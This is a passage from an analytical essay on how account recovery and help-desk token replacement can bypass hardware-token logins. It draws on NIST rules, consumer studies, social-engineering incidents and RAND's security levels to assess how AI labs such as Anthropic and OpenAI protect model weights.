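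Above all, they recommend that sites always require two proofs for recovery. After a successful recovery, the site should end every open session and alert the owner through every available channel. They also suggest letting users choose any two proofs from a single pool of recovery methods and second factors. This would improve most of the sites they tested, but it seems wrong for an account that relies on a hardware token. If the pool contains a mailbox, a phone number and a token, an intruder can choose the mailbox and the phone without needing the token.

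### Whether people keep their backup codes

Backup codes are the obvious alternative to a lenient support team, but they work only if people keep them. In *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes*, Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues (2024) studied users of Tuta, an encrypted email service. Tuta can't decrypt its users' mail, so its support team can't restore a mailbox for someone who has lost both the password and the code. This is a rare example of strict recovery that support staff can't be persuaded to bypass.

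The researchers, who included a member of Tuta's staff, surveyed 281 users. Of the 229 who knew about the code, 78 kept it in a password manager, 32 had written it down, 25 had printed it and 29 had saved it as a file or image. Only 34 had a second copy or used more than one method, and 84 didn't know or weren't sure how to view the code again or replace it.

The most popular choice has a drawback. A Tuta user with a second factor needs any two of three things to recover the account:

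account = (password AND second factor) OR (password AND code) OR (second factor AND code)

The middle route requires only one item if the user keeps both the password and the code in a password manager. As Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, someone who gets into the manager no longer needs the second factor. The same would apply to an employee who stores a work password and backup codes together.

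Only 29 of the people surveyed had tried to recover their account. Twenty succeeded and seven lost the account for good. The survey probably understates such losses, because the invitation went out in a newsletter to people who could still read their mail. So the researchers also analysed 196 discussions about recovery on Tuta's Reddit forum. In 37 of them, the user had lost both the password and the recovery code. In another 31, the user had the code but it did not work, sometimes for reasons as small as confusing the digit 1 with a capital I. Occasionally prompting users to enter the code would catch many of these problems while they can still log in.

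These people were unusually privacy-conscious, and two-thirds cared more about privacy than about the risk of losing access. They tended to rank recovery codes among the most secure methods and email among the least secure. Yet they also rated email the easiest to use, and 49 of the 281 wanted Tuta to add email recovery. Employees who care less about security would presumably push harder for an easier recovery method.

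### What changes with passkeys

Since 2022, large technology companies have promoted passkeys as a replacement for passwords. A passkey uses the same kind of key pair as a hardware token, but it usually syncs between a person's devices through an account with a company such as Apple or Google. People lose access less often because a new phone can download the old phone's passkeys, but recovery depends on the account that stores them. Syncing also copies the private key off the device, which rules out AAL3, NIST's highest login level.

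Adding a passkey to an account doesn't remove weaker ways to log in unless the site disables them. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, built software that detects passkey support on login pages and ran it on the 100,000 most popular websites. Large services that have adopted passkeys mostly offer them alongside passwords and older second factors. A user who adds a passkey to such an account gets a login that resists phishing, but an intruder can still use the password and its recovery process.

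Wang and colleagues examined how login, second factors and password reset worked together on 50 major websites between August and October 2024. They wrote each site's rules as a logical expression, much like those for access graphs, and simplified it to find the smallest sets of proofs that would open the account. On some sites, two-factor login was no stronger, or hardly stronger, than a single factor. This can happen when the same mailbox is used to reset the password and receive the login code. Sites also differed in what they let a passkey replace.

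Other recent work examines how sites implement and manage passkeys. In *The State of Passkeys*, Jannett, Mayer and colleagues analysed 872 websites that accept passkeys and found major differences in how users add and delete them. They attacked the login process on 103 sites and found 53 vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons studied what it is like to set up, use and remove passkeys on 111 sites in early 2025, and also found wide variation. But these studies don't test what a support agent does for a caller who has lost every device. The best public evidence on that still seems to be the two experiments published in 2023.

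### The case for lenient recovery

Websites have reason to make account recovery easy, so these results don't necessarily show simple carelessness. Nearly everyone who asks for help with a lost phone really has lost one, and people who are refused can lose purchases, photographs or a business's social media account. Amft and colleagues also note that people who have been locked out may leave the service or avoid MFA in future, which would make their accounts less secure overall.

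Stricter recovery checks would lock out many honest users. A thief who takes someone's phone may also take the wallet with their identity card in it, and not everyone has an identity card. Spare hardware tokens cost money. *The Never-Ending Story of Authentication* (Tiefenau, 2025), a dissertation that includes the 78-service test, also reports a follow-up study of the backups people have. It found that only a minority could recover accounts protected by a second factor if websites stopped accepting personal information as proof of identity.

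The disagreement between the two sides is largely about costs. Suppose a support team can't tell owners from impostors at all. Let q be the share of requests that come from impostors, L the cost of locking out an owner, and T the cost of letting an impostor in. Helping everyone costs qT per request on average, and refusing everyone costs (1 − q)L. Helping everyone is therefore the cheaper policy when:

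T / L < (1 − q) / q

If one request in 200 comes from an impostor, the right-hand side is 199, so leniency does less harm overall as long as a takeover does less than 199 times the harm of a lockout. These numbers are made up, but the condition may well hold for a lightly used shopping account. It almost certainly doesn't hold for an account that can copy a frontier model's weights, because locking out an engineer loses some days of work, while a single takeover could lose the weights permanently. The share of impostors would also rise once attackers learned that the support team helps everyone, so a lenient policy that seems to do little harm at first can later do a lot.

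The calculation also assumes the worst about the support team, and a better identity check changes the choice altogether. Saxe's article for IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, describes a bank with a strong online login whose customers can regain access fairly easily by taking government identification to a branch. The bank can do this because it has branches and already knows who its customers are. An employer normally has the same advantages, at least for staff who can reach an office. It can also follow Amft and colleagues' advice to websites, which is to use account setup to collect whatever proof recovery will need.

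## How organisations replace a lost hardware token

The consumer studies may not apply to employees of an AI lab. A lab knows its staff and can ask someone who has lost a token to come to a desk in person.

Employers can do what the objection describes, but not all of them do. In a company with thousands of staff, the person who answers the phone probably doesn't know the caller, and may work for a contractor. The caller may be abroad or live hours from an office. A mistake can also do more damage than it does at a website. An employer's identity provider signs staff in to many other systems, so one replacement token issued to the wrong person may give an attacker access to email, source code and files.

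### From the lost token to the new one

When an employee reports a lost token, the organisation usually cancels it, checks the employee's identity, gives them temporary access, enrols a new token and sends a notice. NIST covers most of these steps in its login standard, which it wrote for US government systems but other organisations can choose to adopt.

An employee can report a lost token with one factor, such as a password or a spare token, and the organisation may even act after checking only a phone number or an email address. Such a low standard is sensible because a report only takes access away, and NIST considers it usually worse to leave a compromised token active than to cancel one by mistake. However, an intruder could report someone else's token as lost and then ask for a replacement, so the organisation shouldn't treat the report as evidence of who the caller is.

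The organisation can then suspend the token or cancel it permanently. Cancellation suits a stolen token, but if the token may only be misplaced, suspension lets the owner reactivate it after logging in with another valid factor. NIST requires prompt action and recommends that each organisation set its own time limit. Disabling a token prevents new logins but may not end sessions that are already open, so a lab needs to close those too.

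Next the employee has to prove who they are, and most of the incidents described below went wrong at this step. The new token may then take days to arrive. Until it does, the lab can lend the employee a token from a local office, issue a temporary code, or give no access. A borrowed token keeps the login as strong as before. A temporary code is quick, but a fake website can steal it like any other typed code, so it seems reasonable to let it open a calendar but not the model weights. Giving no access is the safest choice, but the employee loses some days of work. If the work can't wait, the lab needs an emergency account with its own rules.

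To enrol a new token, the employee normally has to log in at either the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level the new token will be used for, whichever is lower. An employee with a spare token can do this and doesn't need account recovery. For everyone else, recovery replaces that login.

Some tokens can also provide evidence of their make and capabilities. NIST mentions this feature, called attestation, as an option for high-assurance uses. A lab could use it to accept only the model of token it issues. This would stop an impostor from enrolling an ordinary phone app, but the impostor could still buy and enrol a token of the same model unless the lab also tracks individual tokens. NIST requires a record of the date and time of every enrolment and recommends recording its source, such as the network address. An assessor can check these records for replacements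 that nobody can explain.

### Choosing the proof of identity

| Proof | What speaks for it | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Spare token | Keeps the full strength of the login, and nobody has to make a judgement | The spare and its PIN |
| Saved code | Works at night and abroad, without any staff | The paper or file that holds the code |
| Manager's confirmation | The manager knows the employee | The manager's account, or a story the manager believes |
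| Help desk, by phone or video | Quick, and works for remote staff | Personal details, or a convincing voice or face |
| Appearance in person | Staff can compare the face, the badge and the records | The nerve to turn up, and perhaps a forged badge |

A spare token is the best choice for most people, and a saved code is a cheap alternative, as long as the employee stores them safely. The other three methods depend on someone's judgement, and the details of the procedure matter a lot.

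In guidance from its security business Mandiant, Google Cloud advises help desks to reject any request that rests only on an employee number, a US social security number or a manager's name, because criminals already hold this information from earlier breaches. The agent should call the employee back on a number already known to be good, since a caller can fake the number shown on the agent's screen. The agent should also get approval from the employee's known manager through a separate channel, and see the employee on a live video call. If video isn't possible, the employee may have to come in.

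Calling the manager only helps if the agent starts the call. A manager's number supplied by the caller could belong to an accomplice.

Video is better than voice alone, but German hackers defeated video identity checks in 2022, and software for altering a face during a call has improved since. As an inexpensive extra check, Google Cloud suggests that the agent email the caller's manager a still from the video, so that the manager can raise the alarm if the caller is a stranger. In separate advice, Google Cloud treats positive identification as the minimum for privileged accounts, both at initial enrolment and for later changes. The methods it lists are checks on camera or in person, identity documents and challenge questions.

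Before replacing a lost token for someone who can access the weights, a lab could require that person to get a manager's approval and appear in person. The delay seems tolerable because it would affect so few employees.

### The recovery rules in the US standard

Temoshok and colleagues require an organisation to offer at least one of the standard's four recovery methods: saved codes, codes sent to an address on file, codes sent to a trusted associate (a "recovery contact"), and a repeated identity check. The table gives the minimum requirements for these codes and for binding codes, which link a new token to an account when the token is on a different device from the one already logged in.

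| Code | Minimum length | Longest validity |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | 64 random bits | Until used or replaced |
| Recovery code by text message or voice call | Six digits | 10 minutes |
| Recovery code by email | Six digits | 24 hours |
| Recovery code by post, contiguous United States | Six digits | 21 days |
| Recovery code by post, elsewhere | Six digits | 30 days |
| Recovery code through a recovery contact | Six digits | As above, plus 24 hours |
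| Binding code | 40 bits with an account identifier, otherwise 112 bits | 10 minutes |

A code of 64 random bits has about 18 billion billion possible values, so nobody will guess it. A six-digit code has only a million, so its security depends much more on the limit the organisation must place on wrong guesses. The organisation must store saved codes in hashed form, scrambled so that nobody can readily reverse them, and must replace each one after use.

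Users can register at least two recovery addresses. To confirm an address it hasn't already checked, the organisation sends a code there. This proves that the user can read messages sent to the address, but not that nobody else can. The same is true of a recovery contact, and an employee could enter a second mailbox of their own as the contact's without the code revealing it.

NIST also lets organisations use their own recovery method, such as having the user talk to a help-desk agent, if they analyse the risk and document the method. A help desk can therefore fit within the standard, but the recovery rules don't specify what the agent must check. They also don't make clear whether an agent's decision could replace the proofs that stronger accounts require.

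The number of proofs depends on the strongest login the account supports. If that is AAL1, one recovery code is enough. For AAL2, Temoshok and colleagues require one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as a saved code and an emailed one
- one recovery code together with a single login factor that still works
- a repeat of the identity check, if the organisation carried one out originally

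A code by email and another by text message wouldn't seem to qualify, because both belong to the same method.

### A strong login with ordinary recovery

Accounts at AAL3, the highest login level, usually have no stricter recovery rules than accounts at AAL2. The rules depend on a separate scale, the identity assurance level (IAL1 to IAL3), which measures how thoroughly the organisation initially checked the person's identity. If the person was checked at IAL1 or IAL2, their AAL3 account follows the AAL2 recovery rules.

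Only IAL3 changes this. At that level, the organisation records a biometric, such as a face or fingerprint, during an on-site session with a staff member. To recover an AAL3 account, the person must match that record, and the organisation may also ask for the original identity documents.

Suppose an employee was checked at IAL2 and has a token, a PIN and an old password that the account still accepts. Leaving out the other options, the ways in are:

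account = (token AND PIN) OR (password AND emailed code) OR (saved code AND emailed code)

The organisation chose the token because a fake website can't use it to log in. But a fake website can collect a password and a six-digit code, so an intruder could phish for those and recover the account without the token. If the employee has emailed themselves a photograph of their saved recovery code, an intruder needs only access to their mailbox to recover the account.

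The asymmetry probably exists because an organisation can't compare a face with a record it never made. The standard is also a minimum, so a lab can require a biometric match or an appearance in person from anyone. But it has to collect the biometric record while it is sure who the person is, ideally on their first day. An assessor therefore can't infer strong recovery from a lab's claim to use AAL3 logins. The assessor also needs to know how the lab first checked the identities of people who can reach the weights, and what it checks them against after they lose a token.

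Recognising a caller's voice is not a substitute for verifying their identity. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the current edition of its guidelines prohibits biometric comparison by voice and requires face recognition to include a test for fakes such as photographs or masks. The edition also revises the rules on recovery and notices, so a policy written for the earlier edition may be out of date.

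### Who hears about a recovery

NIST requires organisations to support at least two notification addresses for each account, so that notice of a recovery reaches the owner. They must validate at least one of these addresses during any identity check. The notice goes to every address on file except postal ones, and must explain how to object to the recovery.

The organisation normally has to send a letter only when it has no other address for the account holder. But it must always send one when recovery is at AAL3, or when the only other notification address is the one that received the recovery code. This protects against an intruder who controls the email account and deletes the warning.

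The letter is a good defence against a slow fraud, but for a lab it can only be a backstop to faster alerts.

### The standard's three rules for email

The standard prohibits emailed codes at login and the use of insecure channels, such as email, for binding codes. Yet an emailed recovery code can remain valid for 144 times as long as a binding code.

This is partly defensible. Someone who needs a binding code already has a logged-in device and can copy the code from one screen to another, while someone who has lost a token may have few ways to receive a code other than email. Recovering an AAL2 or AAL3 account also requires another proof besides the emailed code, but the defence fails if the mailbox holds or unlocks that proof too.

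A lab needs the exception less than a public service does. If staff email requires the lost token, the code would have to go to a personal mailbox, which the lab doesn't run and can't inspect.

### Cloudflare and the personal mailbox

In June 2012, an intruder got into the work email of Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up. Every account at the company used two-factor authentication. Prince explained in Cloudflare's *Post Mortem* (2012) that his personal Gmail address was the recovery address for his work account. The intruder took over the personal mailbox and used it to reset the work password, and Google's system didn't ask for the second factor.

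Google found the cause within a day and fixed it, describing it as a "subtle flaw affecting not 2-step verification itself, but the account recovery flow".

Prince, in *The Four Critical Security Flaws that Resulted in Last Friday's Hack*, traced the incident to failures at three companies. Each corresponds to a missing control:

- The telephone company's support agent accepted part of a social security number after the caller had failed the security question. A failed check should have ended the request.
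- Google's recovery process for personal accounts left a code on voicemail, without establishing that the right person would hear it.
- Google's recovery process for business accounts could restore access without the second factor.
- Cloudflare sent copies of customers' password-reset emails to an administrative mailbox, so an intruder in that mailbox could take over a customer's account.

Cloudflare noticed the intrusion immediately, but the intruder was in its email accounts for about 28 minutes, probably with interruptions. On a fast connection, that could be long enough to copy a set of weights.

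The company removed the personal address from its systems, stopped using phone numbers for recovery and stopped copying the reset emails. Google closed the flaw long ago, so the case isn't evidence about its current service. But any employer can still leave a personal mailbox as the recovery address for a work account. An assessor can check for this by asking the lab for every recovery address outside its own systems.

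### Help desks that replaced the factor for an impostor

More recent incidents often involve a help desk. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in three other countries, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. According to a July 2025 update, members posed as employees and persuaded help desk staff to reset passwords and move the second factor to a device the group controlled.

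The callers had gathered personal details from social media and leaked databases, and had learnt about the help desk's questions from earlier calls. The help desk lacked an identity check that a stranger couldn't pass by looking up the answers or ringing in advance to find them out.

Once inside, the group registered its own second factors to keep its access. It searched email and chat for signs that anyone had noticed the intrusion, and often joined the calls where security staff planned their response. A lab that posts recovery alerts in an ordinary chat channel could therefore warn the intruder. The group also copied source code and code-signing certificates, so a careless reset can put signing keys at risk too.

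The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant logins and training against deceptive phone calls, but they set no identity check for help desks. Phishing-resistant logins stop some of the group's other methods, such as taking over a victim's phone number or sending login prompts until the victim gives in, but they don't help if a help-desk agent registers the impostor's device.

Companies that handle such intrusions report the same pattern. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes impostors who obtained password resets by phone and then enrolled their own second factor. Okta is well placed to see these enrolments because it sells identity providers. Microsoft describes a customer whose help desk removed a highly privileged user's login device, and the attacker then registered another.

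In a 2026 alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, warned that in "several recent incidents" attackers had persuaded support staff to reset MFA or enrol the attackers' devices. The agency attributes the attacks' success to human trust and identity processes, not to technical flaws in the services.

These reports are good evidence that attackers can use help-desk resets to break into organisations that use MFA. We can't reliably estimate the success rate from them, because they describe attacks that succeeded and failed attempts are rarely publicised. The FBI and CISA also don't distinguish hardware tokens from other second factors, although a help-desk agent may be able to replace either kind.

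### The Clorox lawsuit

In July 2025 Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that callers didn't need a convincing lie to get help from the desk. The case is unusually informative because Clorox has recordings of the calls, but a court has not yet decided what they prove.

According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the suit includes three partial transcripts in which support staff allegedly reset passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name, or otherwise verifying the caller. In one transcript, the caller said they had no password and couldn't connect, and the agent offered to provide one.

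Clorox says it had rules against resetting credentials without verifying identity. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* reports that Cognizant's agents were supposed to use an internal identity-verification system and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox alleges that the caller got past the identity checks twice in one day, and that agents reset MFA as well as passwords.

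Cognizant rejects the blame. In a statement quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, it said Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed". It also said it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, and called Clorox's own defences "inept".

The suit alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. A California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, published on March 25 (Atkins, 2026). The ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

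If Clorox is right, it had a written procedure, but nothing stopped help desk agents from resetting an account without following it. An employer can prevent this by having the software block a reset until the agent records a completed check. Even if an agent had asked for the employee number and manager's name, they would have been weak proof of identity, since Google Cloud tells help desks not to rely on these details.

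Clorox and Cognizant disagree about whose job it was to stop an intruder. Their dispute suggests that any lab using a contractor should agree on those responsibilities before an attack. An assessor can ask the lab to show who is responsible for each check and whether the contractor's agents can reset accounts that have access to the weights.

### Recovery in person at scale

Some employers consider in-person identity checks too slow or too expensive. Transport for London, which runs the city's buses and underground trains, had to use them after an attack in 2024. The UK's National Crime Agency says all 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. The agency cites a reported £29 million in losses and recovery costs, but that covers the entire incident, including 148 systems that stopped working.

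This case is evidence that a large employer can bring all its staff in when it has to. It is not a help-desk case. In the sentencing remarks, *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the judge mentions "social engineering" and sophisticated software but doesn't specify whom the attackers deceived.

A lab needs to do this for far fewer people. If 50 employees can reach the weights and each loses a token once every five years, the lab has about ten replacements a year to handle in person. A weakness in the tokens' cryptography could force it to replace them all at once, so it would help to know in advance how many people the lab could see at its offices in a day.

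### Which consumer findings apply to employers

As with consumer accounts, recovering a work account can require less proof than logging in to it. Google's business accounts had this weakness in 2012, and help desks have since replaced second factors for callers they hadn't properly identified. The US standard permits a milder form of this weakness for most AAL3 accounts.

Email fallback is probably less common at employers, because they have other ways to reach their staff. It can still occur where a work account has a personal recovery address, or where a manager approves a replacement by replying to an email. The help desk is probably the bigger concern, because an agent may be able to replace the token for a caller who controls no mailbox.

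Amft and colleagues found a mismatch between written rules and practice on websites. A similar mismatch seems plausible at employers, although the clearest example, Clorox, rests on allegations. Their figure of 37% for accounts recovered with email alone doesn't apply to employers, because it describes free accounts on 71 websites. There seems to be no comparable public experiment on employers.

Employers also have less excuse than websites for weak account recovery, because they can check who is asking. A lab can stop its help desk from remotely replacing tokens for the few employees who can access the weights, so that a help desk agent who believes an impostor still can't let them in.

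## What AI labs have published about access to weights

An AI lab can stop its help desk from replacing tokens for the few people who can reach the weights. Outsiders who want to know whether a lab does this have to start with what it has published. Anthropic, for example, has described its login and approval rules in some detail, but the main text of its 2025 security report doesn't explain how an employee replaces a lost token.

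The usual standard for judging such documents is a set of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND developed them partly from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

### RAND's five security levels

Each level describes the most capable attackers that a lab could probably keep from its weights:

- SL1: amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately
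- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets
- SL3: major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and the lab's own disgruntled employees
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of a kind that the top countries can run more than 100 times a year
- SL5: most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority

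For each level, RAND lists the minimum security measures it estimates a lab would need, including all those from the levels below. RAND doesn't intend these benchmarks as a formal standard, and a lab might reach the same security by other means.

RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. In an access graph, the two attacks would be alternative routes to the same weights. A lab with excellent software security but a careless help desk would fall short of SL3, because criminal groups are known to attack help desks.

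The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available.

### What the benchmarks require for access

At SL1, every account with sensitive access needs MFA, usually a password plus a text message or an authenticator app. SL2 requires a hardware token for direct access to the weights and for access to code that can read them. The employee must use the token for each such action, or at least again after a short gap, such as 60 seconds. This limits what an intruder can do with a session left open, but it doesn't hinder one who has used account recovery to register a new token.

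The storage rules also become stricter at each level. From SL2, a lab keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them, and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't freely copy them. At SL4, it keeps them on physically separate equipment with tightly controlled outside connections.

SL3 is the first level to limit the number of people with access. RAND suggests these maximums:

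- 20 people who can copy the weights
- 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network
- 100 who can run their own code on them through an interface that restricts how much data comes out

None of these people has standing access, and they must renew their permissions periodically. Security staff review sensitive actions in advance. Each full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

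The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some said a lab can't secure its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Account recovery is one reason to give fewer people access. If each account has the 2.1% yearly chance of a breach from the earlier example, and the accounts fail independently, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 35% for 20 people, 65% for 50 and 88% for 100.

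### Recovery in RAND's benchmarks

At SL2, RAND recommends that labs make reporting a lost device very easy and free of blame, and that they be able to deactivate the device remotely. But its benchmarks for SL1 to SL4 don't specify how the employee should then prove their identity to get a new token. SL3 also includes the measures in a NIST standard for government contractors, which may cover part of this process.

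Some of the general rules at SL3 would improve account recovery if labs applied them there. RAND recommends that labs enforce security policies through software wherever feasible, so that the policies don't depend on people following instructions. One example would be the software block on unchecked help-desk resets, suggested earlier after the Clorox case. RAND also recommends that suppliers whose staff could reach sensitive material be as secure as the lab itself. A contractor that can reset employees' accounts seems to fall under that rule.

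At SL5, RAND rules out recovery. Its "irrecoverable key policy" covers keys that protect the weights or give access to them. If someone loses the password or security key, the data is permanently lost, and "there is no alternative system to escalate a request for access".

Having no recovery process is the strictest possible protection against a silent bypass, because there is no process to abuse. It also means the lab could lose its own model in an accident if no other usable copy survives. Most labs would presumably want a policy between this one and SL2's advice to make reporting easy, but RAND doesn't describe one.

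### What Anthropic has published

In 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It compared this to a vault that two people must open with two keys. It was still putting the control in place at the time.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), by May 2025 an employee who needed access to model weights had to log in with a hardware token, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expired automatically. Anthropic says these controls make it less likely that an attacker who takes over a single account will reach the weights.

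AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic defined and first applied to its model Claude Opus 4. It is on a separate scale from RAND's SL3, despite the shared number.

The table compares RAND's benchmarks with the main text of Anthropic's 2025 report.

| Control | RAND's benchmarks | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tokens | Required from SL2 | Stated |
| Two-party control | Required from SL3 | Stated |
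| Time-limited access | Required from SL3 | Stated, without the length of time |
| Limits on outgoing data | Some interfaces at SL3; all connections, in hardware, at SL4 | Stated in general terms, as "preliminary" |
| Token replacement | Lost devices reported and deactivated from SL2; no identity check specified | Not described |
| Break-glass access | No procedure; at SL5, staff may not break security rules even during an outage | Not described |
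| Key recovery | Prohibited at SL5 for keys to the weights | Not described |

"Not described" means only that the main text of this one report doesn't describe the control. Anthropic may have such a control, and may have described it elsewhere. The table doesn't cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, so it can't show how Anthropic compares with them.

A lab has good reason to keep some details of account recovery private. The criminals described in the FBI and CISA advisory prepared for their calls by learning what the help desk would ask. But a lab could publish its recovery rules without revealing the help desk's questions. For example, it could say that nobody can remotely replace a token for an employee with access to the weights, which would help an assessor a lot and an impostor very little.

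### Exceptions to the published controls

Anthropic also says it is still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". This admission is useful because most large organisations have exceptions and few mention them. But Anthropic doesn't say how many it has or which controls they affect. They could range from letting an old program run on a few laptops to letting an administrator skip an approval. An assessor should ask for the full list and add each relevant exception to the access graph.

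An exception can also turn off the records that would reveal a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had collected feedback on its models from about 50,000 people through outside vendors. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logging of flagged conversations.

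The case involved conversations with a model, not the weights. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same caution seems reasonable for exceptions to login and approval rules, particularly if the lab relies on logs to detect misuse of those exceptions.

### Which attackers Anthropic's controls are meant to stop

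Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It left out "sophisticated" insiders and state hackers who specifically target the company.

Anthropic defines these two kinds of insider by their access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider can't get into those systems. Sophisticated insiders, the excluded group, therefore include every employee whose account could lead an intruder to the weights.

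ASL-3 still covers stolen accounts, because a criminal who takes over an employee's account is an outside attacker. But once the takeover succeeds, the criminal can make the same requests as the employee, so controls that aren't meant to stop the employee may not stop the criminal either. RAND similarly says that protection against insiders also helps against attackers who pose as them.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the group of insiders its policy leaves out. According to its list of changes, the policy had previously left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version left out all sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 has no such exception, so a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

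Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that version 3 requires protection against insider threats. For the industry as a whole, it recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. The latest version listed on Anthropic's policy page, which was last updated in December 2026, is 3.4, in force since July 2026.

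The newer policy sets a higher goal, but Anthropic hasn't reached it yet. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its current safeguards still didn't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

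### OpenAI and unreleased models

Labs often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, argues that these models need the strongest protection. Outsiders know very little about these models, some of which have had their safety training removed for research and some of which have access to the systems that train other models.

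OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes the framework's rule that models at or approaching OpenAI's "Critical" capability level need extra safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the models. However, the analysis finds that the details of those safeguards are vague or missing, and it makes the same criticism of frontier AI companies in general.

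It also finds some evidence that OpenAI may be adopting measures similar to two of Anthropic's, blocking unapproved software and limiting outgoing data, although OpenAI has published less about them. An assessor can't tell from this whether OpenAI's controls are weaker or only less well documented.

According to the analysis, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. An intruder who can read staff messages may learn who approves access and what a normal request looks like. A lab that relies on approvals therefore has to protect those messages as well as the weights.

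### Reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

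Anthropic disputed the *Financial Times* report's description of the reviews, and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is fair, particularly on recovery. A reviewer outside the company can read its policies and interview former staff, but can't see who can reset a token or how often someone skips an approval. Such a review could miss good controls that a lab keeps secret, but it could equally miss a bad help desk, so the lack of access doesn't show that the rating was too low.

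Anthropic's own risk report is stronger evidence on whether the company has reached SL4, because companies have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. If its current safeguards aren't designed to stop capable state attackers, Anthropic can't be at SL4. Whether it fully meets SL3 is harder to judge. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3 but doesn't assess them control by control.

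*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen said better security would require labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten controls on suppliers and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that labs could do much more and that governments should require them to.

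A lab could make token replacement stricter now, even if SL4 is years away, and doing so would cost far less than rebuilding a data centre. The earlier estimate was about ten replacements a year for a group of 50 people.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, people gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because it was good at finding security flaws in software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, describes them using the model while it ran on systems they weren't supposed to reach. It doesn't describe the model itself getting out, though its headline could suggest that. One of the users worked for a contractor to Anthropic.

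The weights don't appear to have been involved. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks, according to The Next Web. The report appears to describe the same incident, because the dates, the model and the role of a contractor all match, although The Next Web doesn't explicitly connect the two accounts. Soon after the first reports of the incident, Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

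According to the risk report, a few contractors at companies that label training data used models outside their assigned work. No control reliably limited which models each contractor could use. Anthropic was able to stop the access within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was still on systems it controlled. It couldn't have cut off access to a stolen copy of the weights.

Anthropic learnt of the problem from an outside tip. By then, the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two of them. The case shows that a frontier lab can fail to notice unauthorised access for much longer than the half-hour a thief might need to copy the weights. Nobody used account recovery to get in, so this wasn't a silent bypass in the sense used here.

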